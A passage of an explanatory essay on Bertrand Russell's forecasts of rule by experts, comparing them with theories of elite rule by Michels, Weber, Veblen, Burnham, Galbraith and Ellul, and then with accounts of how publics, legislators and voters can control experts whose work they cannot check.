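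Computing fits his forecast better, though the Soviet Union fell behind later than he expected. Soviet engineers built one of the fastest machines in Europe in the early 1950s. At the end of the 1960s their government chose to copy IBM's computers instead of developing its own designs, and by the 1980s the country was years behind in microelectronics, on which advanced weapons increasingly depended. Dictatorship probably contributed, but not quite in the way Russell described. Soviet ideologists denounced cybernetics, the study of control and communication, as a false science, but they had stopped by the late 1950s. Central planning, which gave factories little reason to change what they made, and Western export controls probably did more lasting damage.

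Physics escaped a purge because the rulers needed it. Soviet officials planned a conference in 1949 to rid physics of supposedly bourgeois ideas, then cancelled it, reportedly after scientists on the bomb project warned that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics. Stalin's government relaxed its dogma when its own military power was at stake, but enforced it in genetics, where peasants suffered the consequences.

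George Orwell had seen this possibility in January 1939, when he reviewed *Power* in *The Adelphi*. He admired the book but found Russell less convincing on how people might escape dictatorship. Russell had suggested that dictators' lies put their followers at a disadvantage against people who know the facts. Orwell replied that a ruling caste could deceive its followers without deceiving itself, and that such a society might be perfectly stable. The Soviet bomb supports Orwell's view, at least for subjects that a government knows it needs. A science is harder to protect when nobody has discovered its military uses yet, and Soviet computing may have suffered partly for that reason.

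Russell was right about the outcome in one case, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 while its democratic rivals survived. He had also expected dictatorships to become lazy and slow to adapt, which describes the later Soviet leadership fairly well. But one collapse with many causes cannot show that scientific dictatorships in general "will perish through not being sufficiently scientific".

He made one exception, for a world-wide dictatorship, because it would have no rival to take advantage of its scientific decline. In *The Scientific Outlook* he had already imagined discovery slowly dying out under a world oligarchy, as young scientists hide their new ideas until they are senior enough to publish them, and by then have usually forgotten them.

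That exception is a problem for Russell's own programme. The 1952 book ends with the conditions for a stable scientific society, and the first is a single world government with a monopoly of armed force. Such a government would end the wars that make states so powerful, but also the rivalry that he expected to bring dictatorships down. If an oligarchy captured it, Russell's argument gives no reason to expect the oligarchy to fall.

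Russell wanted the world government to be a federation with strictly defined powers. Those limits would help if they held, but he had observed in *Power* that the federal government of the United States had gained at the expense of the states ever since the Constitution. He added that a world federation that won a war against secession would be "immeasurably strengthened".

### Dividing power inside the state

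In the last chapter of *Power*, Russell sorted the conditions for what he called the taming of power into political, economic, propaganda and psychological ones. He considered democracy essential but not enough. He thought it prevented certain evils without ensuring good government, and that a majority could still oppress a minority, as Britain had oppressed Ireland.

Russell had little faith in the traditional remedy of separating the legislature, the executive and the courts. He thought it had come to seem incompatible with efficiency. Keeping the War Office apart from the army's command had protected Britain against military dictatorship, but it had disastrous results in the Crimean War. He proposed instead that associations should watch over particular liberties and criticise officials who exceeded their powers. He also wanted a second police force to prove people innocent and to investigate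 crimes committed by the first.

Russell agreed with the socialists that public ownership of all large-scale industry and finance was necessary for taming power, but he denied that it was sufficient, because ownership is not control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who had studied large American corporations, found that the directors together usually owned only one or two per cent of the shares and yet ran the company as they liked. Russell thought a citizen would be even more helpless against the state than a shareholder was against the directors. He gave the example of a battleship, which is public property, though a citizen who tried to exercise an owner's rights on board would soon be stopped.

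So Russell proposed to put economic and political power in the same hands and then divide it again. In the 1952 book, he said that each body, from a town to a nation, should control its home affairs and leave its foreign affairs to the larger body above it. The same would apply to industries, whose "foreign" affairs are their access to raw materials and the quantity and price of what they sell. Each industry should control everything else. The state might announce each January what it would pay for coal of various qualities and leave the methods of mining to the miners. If they found a better method, they would get more coal or shorter hours. Railway workers, some of whom had found the state as remote an employer as a private company, would elect their own management.

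In *Authority and the Individual* (1949), the book of his BBC Reith Lectures, Russell defends the same general division. He argues that central government should look after security and justice, and leave as much room as it can for the initiative of individuals and smaller groups.

These schemes would spread decisions more widely, but the centre could take them back. Russell came close to admitting this when he praised bodies that belong to the state but largely run themselves, such as the universities, the Royal Society, the BBC and the Port of London Authority. If communists won a majority in the Royal Society or the BBC, he wrote, Parliament would no doubt curtail its liberties. This problem had already arisen at the BBC during the General Strike of 1926. Russell spent the strike in a remote village that followed the news on the wireless, and he recalled that the government used the broadcasts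 to put its own case and conceal the strikers'. The villagers laughed at the Home Secretary, but they had hardly any other source of news.

Russell therefore wanted explicit guarantees for criticism, especially under socialism, where the government would own every hall and printing press. He suggested, for example, a single newspaper with different pages for different parties, so that readers would see opinions they disliked. Brittan objected that this would invite the real abuse of power. Brittan has a point, because whoever allots the pages could also take them away.

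Russell thought the psychological conditions were in some ways the hardest to meet. Frightened and excited people follow leaders blindly, so he wanted schools to make children more sceptical and less prone to mass enthusiasm. Above all, he wanted to prevent war, because he believed that a world free from the fear of war would in time find ways to restrain its rulers, whatever its form of government or economic system. He gave little evidence for this, and it fits badly with his later view that a dictatorship without foreign enemies might last indefinitely.

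Russell's pamphlet *What Is Democracy?* (1953) gives a more modest example of controlled power. British judges had interpreted trade-union law against the unions, which delayed the popular will without defeating it. In the best-known case, in 1901, the House of Lords, acting as the highest court, allowed the Taff Vale railway company to sue a union for losses from a strike. After the 1906 election, Parliament passed a law protecting unions from such claims. Judges are experts, and few railwaymen could have followed their reasoning, but every union member could understand that a strike might now bankrupt the union. Voters also had a party to support, and a single Act could fix the problem. Most of the decisions that worried Russell lack at least one of these advantages.

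### What did Russell think was inevitable?

Russell's confidence did not simply grow or fade over the years. In 1924 he thought government power would probably increase further. In 1931 he expected one oligarchy to win control of the world, and said that "nothing less" would let a society with scientific technique survive. Even if that were true, a world state might still not come about, because societies sometimes fail to do what their survival requires. Russell himself allowed for this when he wrote that scientific civilisation might prove unstable.

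Russell made his strongest claim in 1938, when he said that the union of economic and political power had an "irresistible impersonal character", like the developments Marx had prophesied. He made no exception for countries that resisted. But he did not think tyranny had to follow, since that depended on whether people built democracy, devolution and legal protection into the combined system.

By 1952 Russell had limited his claim about merging to cases where people did not resist. He did not soften his claims about the growing power of officials or about what an oligarchy already in office would become.

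The later position is easier to defend, but it is a much weaker claim. A democracy with modern industry and several independent centres of power would refute Russell's 1938 claim but not his 1952 one.

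## How do other theories of unavoidable elite rule differ from Russell's?

Several other twentieth-century writers thought that a small elite would rule under any constitution. Most began from the fact that a complicated society cannot do without certain people, such as party secretaries, civil servants or engineers. They disagreed about which of these people matter most and whether being hard to replace is enough to give anyone power.

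### Leaders whom nobody can replace

The sociologist Robert Michels looked for oligarchy where people had tried hardest to avoid it. His *Political Parties* (1911) is mainly about the German Social Democrats, a workers' party that believed in equality and elected its officials. If a few leaders ran even this party, other organisations were unlikely to escape oligarchy.

In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, Michels begins by arguing that large organisations need delegates, because ten thousand members cannot keep meeting to settle every dispute. At first the members watch their delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a representative could not open wage negotiations until every member had signed his authorisation, and anyone could look through the accounts. But delegates eventually have to know about labour law and taxation, the party starts paying some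 of them to work full-time, and after a few years hardly anyone else could do the job. In 1906 the German party opened a school for officials in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labour movement or got a post there straight after the course, and the other forty went back to manual labour.

Leaders can exploit being hard to replace. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned because they disagreed with the party's members about a general strike. All but three won their seats back. Michels thought the deputies were daring the party to manage without them, though they appeared to be submitting to the voters. He concluded that organization always leads to oligarchy.

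Knowledge matters in Michels's theory, as it did in Russell's, but it is mostly knowledge of how to run a party. Technology plays no part in the argument, so a large party of hand-loom weavers should become an oligarchy just as a large party of electricians would. The theory therefore supports only half of the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts. Michels expected officials to escape their members' control, but he did not attribute this to science. The theory also doesn't support the claim that an oligarchy must concentrate power, because several parties could each be an oligarchy and still have to compete for votes. Michels noted that rival parties within a state keep clashing and have to leave one another some freedom.

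Michels also doubted that better communications would help, and the internet has made it possible to test this. On a wiki, a website that its users write together, any member can address all the others at no cost. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, analysed the records of 683 wikis that had grown large and complex, and found that they supported Michels's law. Cheap publishing, which some might have hoped would answer Russell's complaint about newspapers, evidently does not prevent oligarchy by itself. But wiki administrators have little power over members, because anyone who dislikes them can leave, and can often copy the pages and start again elsewhere.

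### Two parties in a printers' union

The best-known counterexample to Michels's iron law is the International Typographical Union, which organised printers in North America. Two permanent parties competed for its offices, and the American sociologist Lipset said this political system showed that the iron law "was not made of iron". Lipset (1988) recalled first writing about the union for a graduate course in 1943, when he thought Michels best explained why socialist movements so often betrayed their own ideals. He later surveyed printers in New York with Martin Trow and James Coleman. They sampled whole workshops so that they could compare similar men in large and small shops, and their main sample was only 434 men. Their book, *Union Democracy* (1956), made the union famous.

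*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) lists the conditions that Lipset and his co-authors thought had kept the printers' union democratic. Printers were skilled and well educated, and they spent time together outside work. Their local branches were largely independent of the national office, and their officials earned hardly more than they did. These conditions undermine Michels's mechanism. If hundreds of members could do the president's job, no president is indispensable, and one who loses an election can return to the print shop without losing much income. However, the original study had no precise way to estimate how much each condition contributed, as AcaWiki's summary of it, *Union democracy*, points out, so another union would not know which ones to copy.

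The printers' democracy did not last, either. Levi and colleagues report that Stratton re-examined the union nearly thirty years later and found that it too had drifted toward oligarchy. Stratton took this as support for Michels, but the support is rather weak, because a law that takes decades to come true allows members decades of democracy first.

The West Coast dockworkers' union is harder for Michels to explain. Its members were not highly educated, but they voted directly on contracts and strikes, could recall their leaders easily, and met every day in a hiring hall where the union shared out the work. Levi and colleagues found that the union was still democratic after shipping containers transformed the job and cut the membership. The researchers chose this union because it was unusual, so it shows that a union can stay democratic under technological change, not that most do. Other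 research they cite found that sitting officials rarely lose elections in American and British unions.

Re-election is ambiguous evidence, though, since members may keep a leader because they are satisfied. Strauss (1991), in *Union Democracy*, prefers to ask whether members can oppose their leaders without suffering badly for it. He describes two lightly fictionalised union branches. In a 3,000-member factory branch, only about 3% attend meetings, yet officials often lose elections because everyone can see how well they are doing. In a builders' branch, attendance is higher, but the official who runs it is always travelling between sites, so members see less of his work and he is safer in his job. If these branches are typical, members' ability to judge results matters more than their attendance, which is closer to Russell's argument about knowledge than to Michels's argument about size.

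### The minister and the permanent official

Max Weber, a German sociologist and a friend of Michels, was more concerned with the state. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that a political master is always a "dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is a king, a parliament or the whole electorate. Officials usually keep their posts for life and know what is in the files, and they protect this advantage by keeping the files secret. In his view they naturally prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

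Russell argues that voters cannot follow monetary policy because it is difficult, whereas Weber argues that parliament is ignorant partly because officials keep what they know secret.

Weber gives the example of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose angry decrees against serfdom failed because his officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur. An absolute king was in some ways weaker than a constitutional one, because everything he knew came from his officials, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism. But the nobles who owned the serfs also opposed the decrees, and many local officials were nobles, so Frederick may have lost more to an interest group than to superior knowledge.

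Weber himself raised the strongest objection to reading him as a prophet of expert rule. He denied that officials must be gaining power just because a modern state cannot do without them, since slaves were equally indispensable in ancient economies and had no power. (He was replying partly to Michels, although their dispute was about whether workers as a class gain power from being needed.) He also thought that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gets control of it, in which case it is hardly ruling the country. An invading army, for example, needs to replace only the people at the top. Bismarck had reduced his ministers to complete dependence, so when he left office in 1890 he was surprised to see them carry on as if nothing much had happened.

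Both points can be true, because officials may be able to obstruct an order they dislike without being able to choose the government's aims. On this reading, Weber supports a mild version of the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts, and he left open whether officials' power was growing.

Weber thought that bureaucracy concentrates equipment and money in the hands of whoever is in charge, as when a state supplies its soldiers with weapons that they once brought themselves. But he thought private firms knew more about their own business than officials did, since a firm that gets its figures wrong may go bankrupt. In a 1918 essay he argued that state and private bureaucracies partly check each other, and that abolishing private capitalism would merge them into one hierarchy. Russell had a similar fear about socialism, but for Weber the merger depended on a political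 choice that a country could decline to make.

### Why the engineers never took over

The American economist Thorstein Veblen thought that engineers could run the United States. In *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen (1921) argued that modern industries depend on one another so closely that they work well only under people who understand the whole process. He thought owners no longer understood it. They held back production to keep prices up, and did so clumsily because they could not understand their technicians' advice. Technicians were far less than 1% of the population, but a strike by them would bring industry to a halt, so owners kept their position only "on sufferance of the engineers". Yet engineers were not running the country by 1920, which suggests that being indispensable is not enough to gain power.

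Veblen had little evidence for his claims about what engineers could achieve. He wrote that with a free hand they could raise output by between 300% and 1,200%, but he gave no source for either figure. He was more convincing about their power to halt production, because large strikes had already shown how quickly disruption spreads from one industry to the next.

In the last chapter of the same book, Veblen explains why there was no danger of a revolution. Engineers worked for businessmen who could hire and fire them. They were scattered among many firms, fairly contented, and had never met to agree on a plan. They needed the support of skilled workers in transport and heavy industry, who had little contact or sympathy with them and belonged to rival unions mainly interested in pay. The public, he wrote, saw technicians as "over-specialized cranks" and trusted only businessmen with responsibility.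 Without public consent, a strike would cause brief hardship and change nothing.

I think these obstacles weaken Veblen's theory more than he admitted. A few signalmen can stop a railway, but that doesn't mean they could run it. Running an economy also involves choices that can't be settled by engineering alone, such as whether to use steel for houses or for bridges. Veblen wanted a small central council of engineers to make such choices, and he thought it would need economists as advisers, because few engineers knew much about economics.

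Veblen's book is evidence against the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts, at least for its own time, because owners still gave the orders even though industry depended on experts more than ever. It gives more support to the claim that rule by experts must concentrate power. His proposed council would control raw materials, transport and the distribution of goods, because industries that depend on one another cannot have managers working at cross purposes. Russell feared such central control, but Veblen saw it as a cure for waste.

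### Burnham's managers and Orwell's reply

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently left the Trotskyist movement, believed that managers were already taking over. He argued in a condensed version of *The Managerial Revolution* (1941) that power in any society generally belongs to the people with most control over the means of production. Shareholders had stopped running their companies, he thought, so control was passing to the people who did. He expected these people to run the state as well, as it took over more of industry, and he believed sovereignty was already leaving parliaments. By "managers" he meant a very mixed group. Orwell's *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) lists business executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers.

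Russell wrote in his autobiography, as quoted in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, that Burnham had "taken up and popularized" part of the thesis of *Power*, a book that had otherwise fallen "rather flat". Their theories overlap, but Russell had argued that power, rather than wealth, should be the basic concept in social theory, while Burnham held that political power follows from control of production. Burnham was also much surer of the outcome. He expected three managerial super-states to divide most of the world between them, so his theory supports both the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts and the claim that such an oligarchy must concentrate power.

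Burnham's best evidence was the Soviet Union, where the capitalists had disappeared and the workers had not taken their place. Orwell agreed that no other theory explained the previous fifteen years there so well. But when he checked Burnham's predictions, he found Burnham each time "predicting a continuation of the thing that is happening". In 1940 Burnham had taken a German victory more or less for granted, and had expected Germany to leave Russia alone until Britain was beaten. In late 1941, with German troops outside Moscow, he wrote as if Russia were already breaking up. Three years later, as the Red Army advanced through eastern Europe, he expected it to conquer all of Eurasia. Orwell put this pattern down to a worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible.

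This is a good reason to distrust Burnham's confidence, but, as Orwell admitted, it does not disprove the theory. Orwell thought the general drift of the previous fifty years had almost certainly been toward oligarchy. He also showed the habit he described when, in the same essay, he called capitalism "now obviously doomed", as many people did in 1946.

Orwell also dismissed too quickly the objection that Communist Party chiefs, rather than factory bosses and planners, held power in Russia. He called this a secondary error in Burnham's theory, since the oppressed would hardly care about their oppressors' job titles. But the claim that societies drift toward rule by experts depends on who rules. Stalin's treatment of his engineers suggests that the Soviet Union was an oligarchy that used experts, so Burnham's best case does not show that experts had taken over.

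### Galbraith's committees and Ellul's machine

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith offered a more precise account of how experts could rule inside a company. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he compared the Ford Motor Company's first car, which went on sale within a few months of the company's founding in 1903, with the Mustang of 1964, which took about three and a half years to prepare. By then no single person knew enough about steel, engines, tooling and customers to decide what to build, so specialists pooled their knowledge in committees. A company president who overruled such a committee would be acting on less information than its members had. Galbraith concluded that real power had passed to everyone who contributed knowledge to the group's decisions, whom he called the technostructure. Shareholders would leave them alone as long as profits were adequate.

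Galbraith's theory explains why experts in different fields would act together, which Russell never did. They work for the same company, which needs their combined work to finish its product. The theory strongly supports the claim that experts come to rule, but only for large companies. Galbraith also thought that these companies and the state were growing together and adopting each other's aims, especially in weapons, but he described many corporations with no single centre of power.

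However, owners can overrule a committee by selling the company, even if they do not understand the committee's work. In 1988 the chief executive of RJR Nabisco, a biscuit and cigarette maker, tried to buy the company with a group of partners. He lost to the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts, which paid about $25 billion, most of it borrowed. The employees who knew how to make the company's products had very little say in the sale. Many large American companies changed hands in similar ways during the 1980s, and managers who had felt safe from their shareholders began to worry about the share price.

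Jacques Ellul, a French historian of law and sociologist, thought that nobody was in charge. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his term for any method people adopt because it is the most efficient one available. This includes advertising and office routines as well as machines. When one firm or army finds a better method, its rivals have to copy it or lose. The new method then causes problems that only further methods can solve, as cars led to traffic lights, driving tests and compulsory insurance. An expert who recommends something less efficient is soon replaced by one who doesn't, so competition determines which methods experts carry out.

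The best evidence for Ellul's view is how alike rival systems became. Lenin, who wanted to destroy capitalism, recommended the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system for timing and controlling factory work. If Ellul was right, the claim that technological societies drift toward rule by experts is false as stated, because experts do not rule, but the public has still lost control. He also expected the state to absorb more and more of life, whoever held office, because central administration is efficient. Power would then concentrate, but nobody at the centre could change course.

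Ellul's critics can reply that a method is efficient only for some purpose, and people still choose the purpose. People also sometimes reject a technology, as when the United States Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner in 1971 and Taiwan let its last nuclear reactor close in 2025. Ellul could answer that the airliner would have lost money and that Taiwan may yet restart its reactors. But if adopting a technology and rejecting it both count as obedience to technique, his theory no longer predicts anything.

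### What would refute each theory?

| Theory | Cause of elite rule | Who rules | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Large organisations and questions voters cannot follow | Officials and experts | Voters who keep control of technical decisions for generations |
| Michels | Size, which requires full-time leaders | The leaders of each organisation | Large organisations that go on replacing their leaders |
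| Weber | Officials' knowledge and secrecy | Permanent officials, within limits set by whoever commands them | Untrained ministers who regularly get their way against officials |
| Veblen | Industries that only engineers can run | Owners, until the engineers unite | A united engineers' strike that fails to stop industry |
| Burnham | Control of production, which owners have lost | Managers | Owners or politicians who keep managers under control |
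| Galbraith | Decisions that need many specialists | Specialists and managers in large firms | Outsiders who overrule the specialists and do well |
| Ellul | Pressure to adopt the most efficient method | Nobody | Societies that give up efficient methods for good and still prosper |

The dockworkers' example refutes Michels if he meant a law without exceptions, but not if he meant a strong tendency. Veblen's claim has never been tested, because engineers have never united in the way he described.

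The theories also suggest different remedies. Paying union officials no more than their members earn should help if Michels was right, because losing office would then matter less to them. Publishing government files should help if Weber was right about secrecy. Neither remedy would do much for Russell's voter, who could read every file on a reactor and still not know whether it was safe.

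## Can people control experts whose work they cannot check?

A voter who cannot tell whether a reactor is safe may still have some control over the people who can. Russell's argument in *The Scientific Outlook* depends on the opposite assumption, that people cannot control what they do not understand. He never defended that assumption, and six years earlier the American journalist Walter Lippmann had suggested a way for people to have some control over experts without understanding their work.

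### Judging from outside

Walter Lippmann had as low an opinion of voters' knowledge as Russell did. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he wrote that democratic theory seemed to require citizens with a sound opinion on every public question, and that he had never met one, "from a President of the United States to a professor of political science". Even he could not keep up with public affairs, though following them was his job. A civics textbook he had been reading covered the problems of cities, banks, farms and railways, with no suggestion of how anyone could follow them all while earning a living and bringing up children. He doubted that publishing more facts would help much, since railways already published their accounts and only a few bankers, regulators and shippers read them.

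Lippmann thought the difference that mattered was between insiders and outsiders, and that everybody is an outsider on almost everything. He thought this was why excellent scientists and car manufacturers "often talk such nonsense about politics". He therefore did not conclude that a cleverer class should rule.

Lippmann proposed that outsiders should judge how insiders behave rather than what they decide. People can see whether a rule provokes open protest or widespread disobedience, which is a sign that it works badly, even if they don't know what would work better. They can insist on open debate, in which the two sides tend to expose each other's private interests even if the audience cannot follow the arguments. They can also notice which side refuses to let anyone investigate its claims, which Lippmann considered the most useful test. Villagers near a reactor could apply this test without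 knowing any physics. If the operator calls the cracks in the pressure vessel harmless but won't let an outside engineer look at them, the villagers have a reason to doubt the claim.

Lippmann admitted, however, that the test is useless when both sides welcome an inquiry. An honest operator who has misread the cracks will pass it. Lippmann thought the public should stay out of disputes where it had no such test, and otherwise keep the party in office when things were going well and replace it when they were going badly. This form of control is crude and works only if people can tell how things are going.

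### Where the shoe pinches

The philosopher John Dewey thought people usually could. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he replied to Lippmann that "the man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Experts need to know how a policy affects people, and Dewey thought they would soon lose touch with this if they formed a ruling class. He wanted experts to discover and publish facts, and everyone else to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns, which takes much less skill than discovering them.

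Dewey also doubted that experts could take over quietly. If the masses were as ignorant and jealous as critics of democracy claimed, he wrote, they would be even less fit to submit to intellectuals than to govern themselves, and rule by experts "could not be covered up". Russell later imagined experts easily hiding their rule by leaving politicians in office. He was probably right, because voters angry about interest rates tend to blame the finance minister, and few could name the economist who made the forecast.

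Dewey's comparison with shoes also makes democratic control look somewhat easier than it is, because people know which shoe hurts and who sold it to them. A man who lost his job in 1931 knew he had been harmed, but he could not tell whose decisions were responsible. Dewey conceded much of this. He thought modern industry had spread the effects of decisions so widely that people suffered them without being able to trace them, and he hoped better social research and livelier local communities would help. But some harms are not felt until it is too late to do anything about them. Asbestos workers, for example, typically fell ill twenty years or more after first breathing the dust.

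### What technical knowledge leaves open

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, asked what experts would need to know to deserve power. He used Plato's word "guardianship" for the view that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl tested this view on nuclear strategy, where the case for expert rule seemed strongest because few policies are as complicated and none could harm more people.

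Dahl found that the hardest questions in nuclear strategy were moral ones: whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether it is permissible to risk one in order to prevent one, when a country might use the weapons, what it might aim them at, and when it would do better to surrender. Experts know a good deal that bears on these questions. In a German war game in 1962, for example, between ten and fifteen million people would have died even though the players had chosen only military targets. But a general does not learn from his training whether anything is worth so many deaths, and Dahl suspected that working with the weapons might even dull people's moral sense.

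He also borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A new strain of flu will kill six hundred people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save two hundred of them. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all six hundred, and otherwise saves nobody. Each saves two hundred people on average, so the choice depends on how one feels about gambling with lives. Most people choose the certain rescue. But when the same programmes are described by how many people will die, with four hundred certain deaths under the first and a one-in-three chance of no deaths under the second, most people choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones. An epidemiologist may be much better than a shopkeeper at estimating the odds, but is no better qualified to say whether the gamble is worth taking.

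Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that science has not established. When American planners decided to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile, critics with little more than common sense predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a nuclear attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

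Dahl's argument shows that experts have no special right to choose a society's goals, which is a good reason not to hand government over to them. But it only partly answers Russell, who predicted that experts would end up choosing those goals anyway. For example, Taiwan's nuclear regulator has to judge how much risk is tolerable every time it certifies a plant, and nobody there had to claim a right to rule to do so. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) repeated the old advice to keep experts "on tap, not on top". He admitted that democracies' reliance on experts was a serious problem, but set it aside.

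In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Robert Dahl proposed using a lottery to pick about a thousand citizens, who would study a single issue for perhaps a year and then announce what they would choose. They would have the time that Walter Lippmann thought voters lacked. But they would still have to get most of their facts from experts, so they would need some way to tell which experts to believe.

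### Complaints as fire alarms

Most legislators understand nuclear reactors no better than their voters do. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that legislators can still control agencies. They can use "police patrols", which check a sample of an agency's work for problems. Or they can set up "fire alarms", which are rules that help the people affected find out what an agency is doing, object to it, and take their complaint to a court or to Congress. For example, American law requires agencies to publish most proposed regulations and accept comments before adopting them. Legislators can then wait until somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators who seemed to neglect oversight were often sensibly choosing the method that took less effort.

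Legislators can learn from an alarm where to look, but not who is right. A drug company whose product the regulator has rejected will complain whether or not the drug works. How much legislators learn also depends on how hard it is to complain. If complaining is easy, so many people will do it that a complaint means very little, but if it is very expensive, legislators will hear mainly from the rich. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, criticised both the scholars who equated delegation with abdication and those who assumed that oversight would solve the problem. The value of oversight depends on whether legislators can learn anything from it.

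Fire-alarm oversight works badly when harm is slow or hidden. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes it as a response to something going badly wrong, usually in a way that makes the news. Leaded petrol made the news in 1924, when fumes from the additive killed five workers at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which found no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed, and for decades the exhaust slightly lowered the intelligence of millions of children. Hardly any parents complained, because they could not tell that their children would otherwise have been more intelligent.

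Somebody also has to respond to the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much less about individual legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that alert them. Intervening takes time, and a legislator may prefer to leave it to a colleague. Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, note that earlier research found partisan incentives among the motives for congressional inquiries. Legislators may therefore ignore an alarm that would embarrass their own party. MacDonald (2023) found that one congressional committee devoted a shrinking share of its non-legislative hearings to overseeing agencies, though that committee may not be typical. Even so, Feinstein concludes in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, although Congress is not well designed for it. So complaints probably give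 the public some control over experts, at least when people can tell that something is wrong.

### Setting experts against each other

If ordinary people can't notice a harm, somebody with the right instruments has to look for it. The geochemist Clair Patterson did this for lead. He had learned to measure minute traces of the metal to work out the age of the Earth, and in 1965 he published evidence that Americans had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Until then, the leading authority on lead and health had been Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the lead industry.

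*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, examines when consulting a second expert helps a decision-maker. Both experts know the truth, but each wants to push the decision in some direction. If they want to push it the same way, hearing both reveals no more than hearing the less biased one alone. If they want to push it in opposite directions, it is always better to hear both, and letting them rebut each other can bring out the whole truth. For example, an expert who wants a stricter rule has good reason to expose a colleague who exaggerates in favour of a looser one.

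Rivalry among experts is a problem for Russell, who assumed they would stick together. But rivalry helps only if the experts have different interests. The engineers who work for a reactor's owner, its manufacturer and its regulator may have gone to the same universities, and may hope to work for one another's employers. If they all call the plant safe, the public learns little more than it would from one of them. An operator that chooses its own inspectors can ensure this kind of agreement, and so can an AI company that chooses its own outside evaluators.

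Krishna and Morgan also assume that both experts know the right answer. Economists disagreed about what would end the Depression, and a politician who listened to both schools still had to guess.

### Borrowed judgement

Voters can also decide based on who is making the arguments, without weighing the arguments themselves. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing initiatives on insurance reform, which were probably tedious to read. Premiums were high and rising fast, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million.

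In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to ask voters in Los Angeles County how they had voted on five insurance initiatives, test what they knew about the contents, and ask whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew few details but knew the insurers' position voted much like well-informed voters, while those who knew neither often voted differently. A driver angry about premiums could use her knowledge of which initiatives the insurers were funding to decide how to vote, without reading all five.

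The result is encouraging, but it shows only that badly informed voters can imitate better-informed ones. Lupia did not test whether the better-informed voters had voted in their own interests, and on a subject as confusing as insurance, both groups could have been wrong. His measure of knowledge also gave too much credit to people who left questions unanswered, so some of the voters he counted as well informed may not have been.

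*Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a set of slides on Lupia's work with McCubbins, describes when a voter choosing between two options should trust an adviser who may lie. If nothing restrains the adviser, she should follow his advice only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and might know the answer, because an adviser with opposite interests would lie. But she can also trust an adviser with different interests if the penalty for lying is large enough, if somebody is likely enough to check what he says, or if she can see that he gives something up by speaking. American courts rely on a similar idea when they cannot judge a regulation directly and look instead at how much work the agency put into it.

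Lupia and McCubbins tested these conditions by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails" and earned money either when they were right or when they were wrong. Lupia concluded that, in a range of experimental settings, people can choose competently without knowing the details.

Such cues can fail because voters respond to what they believe about an adviser, and their beliefs may be false. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, the researchers told most respondents that Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, both talk-show hosts, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. A host's view had more effect on people who usually agreed with him and thought he knew about the subject. This effect did not require the host to know anything about prisons. Similarly, an insurance company could mislead voters by paying for advertisements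 by a group with a name like "Drivers for Lower Premiums". Lupia wanted to make it easier to trace who paid for such advertisements, which should help until companies find better ways to hide their payments.

### How much should the public hand over?

All of these methods help people judge or correct experts without understanding their work. The public could instead let an expert decide, and *The Role of Experts and Science in Democracy* suggests the public has the right to do this. Whether it is wise depends on how far the expert's aims differ from the public's, and a standard example from economics can quantify this.

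Suppose a government has to decide how strict a safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the expert knows it. The expert always wants the rule to be 0.1 stricter than it should be, perhaps because people blame regulators for accidents but not for high electricity bills. The public's loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

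If the public ignores the expert, the best it can do is choose 0.5. Its average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The public could do better by asking experts for advice and then deciding for itself, but Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a biased expert cannot credibly give an exact answer. Suppose the expert knows that the answer is 0.5 but wants the public to act on 0.6. If the public believed whatever number it heard, the expert would say 0.6. If the public subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the expert would say 0.7, and soon the numbers would mean nothing.

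A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the expert says only whether the right answer is below or above 0.3, and the public chooses the middle of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the right answer is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is equally far from both choices. If the right answer is lower, the expert prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, the expert prefers 0.65, so the expert has no reason to lie.

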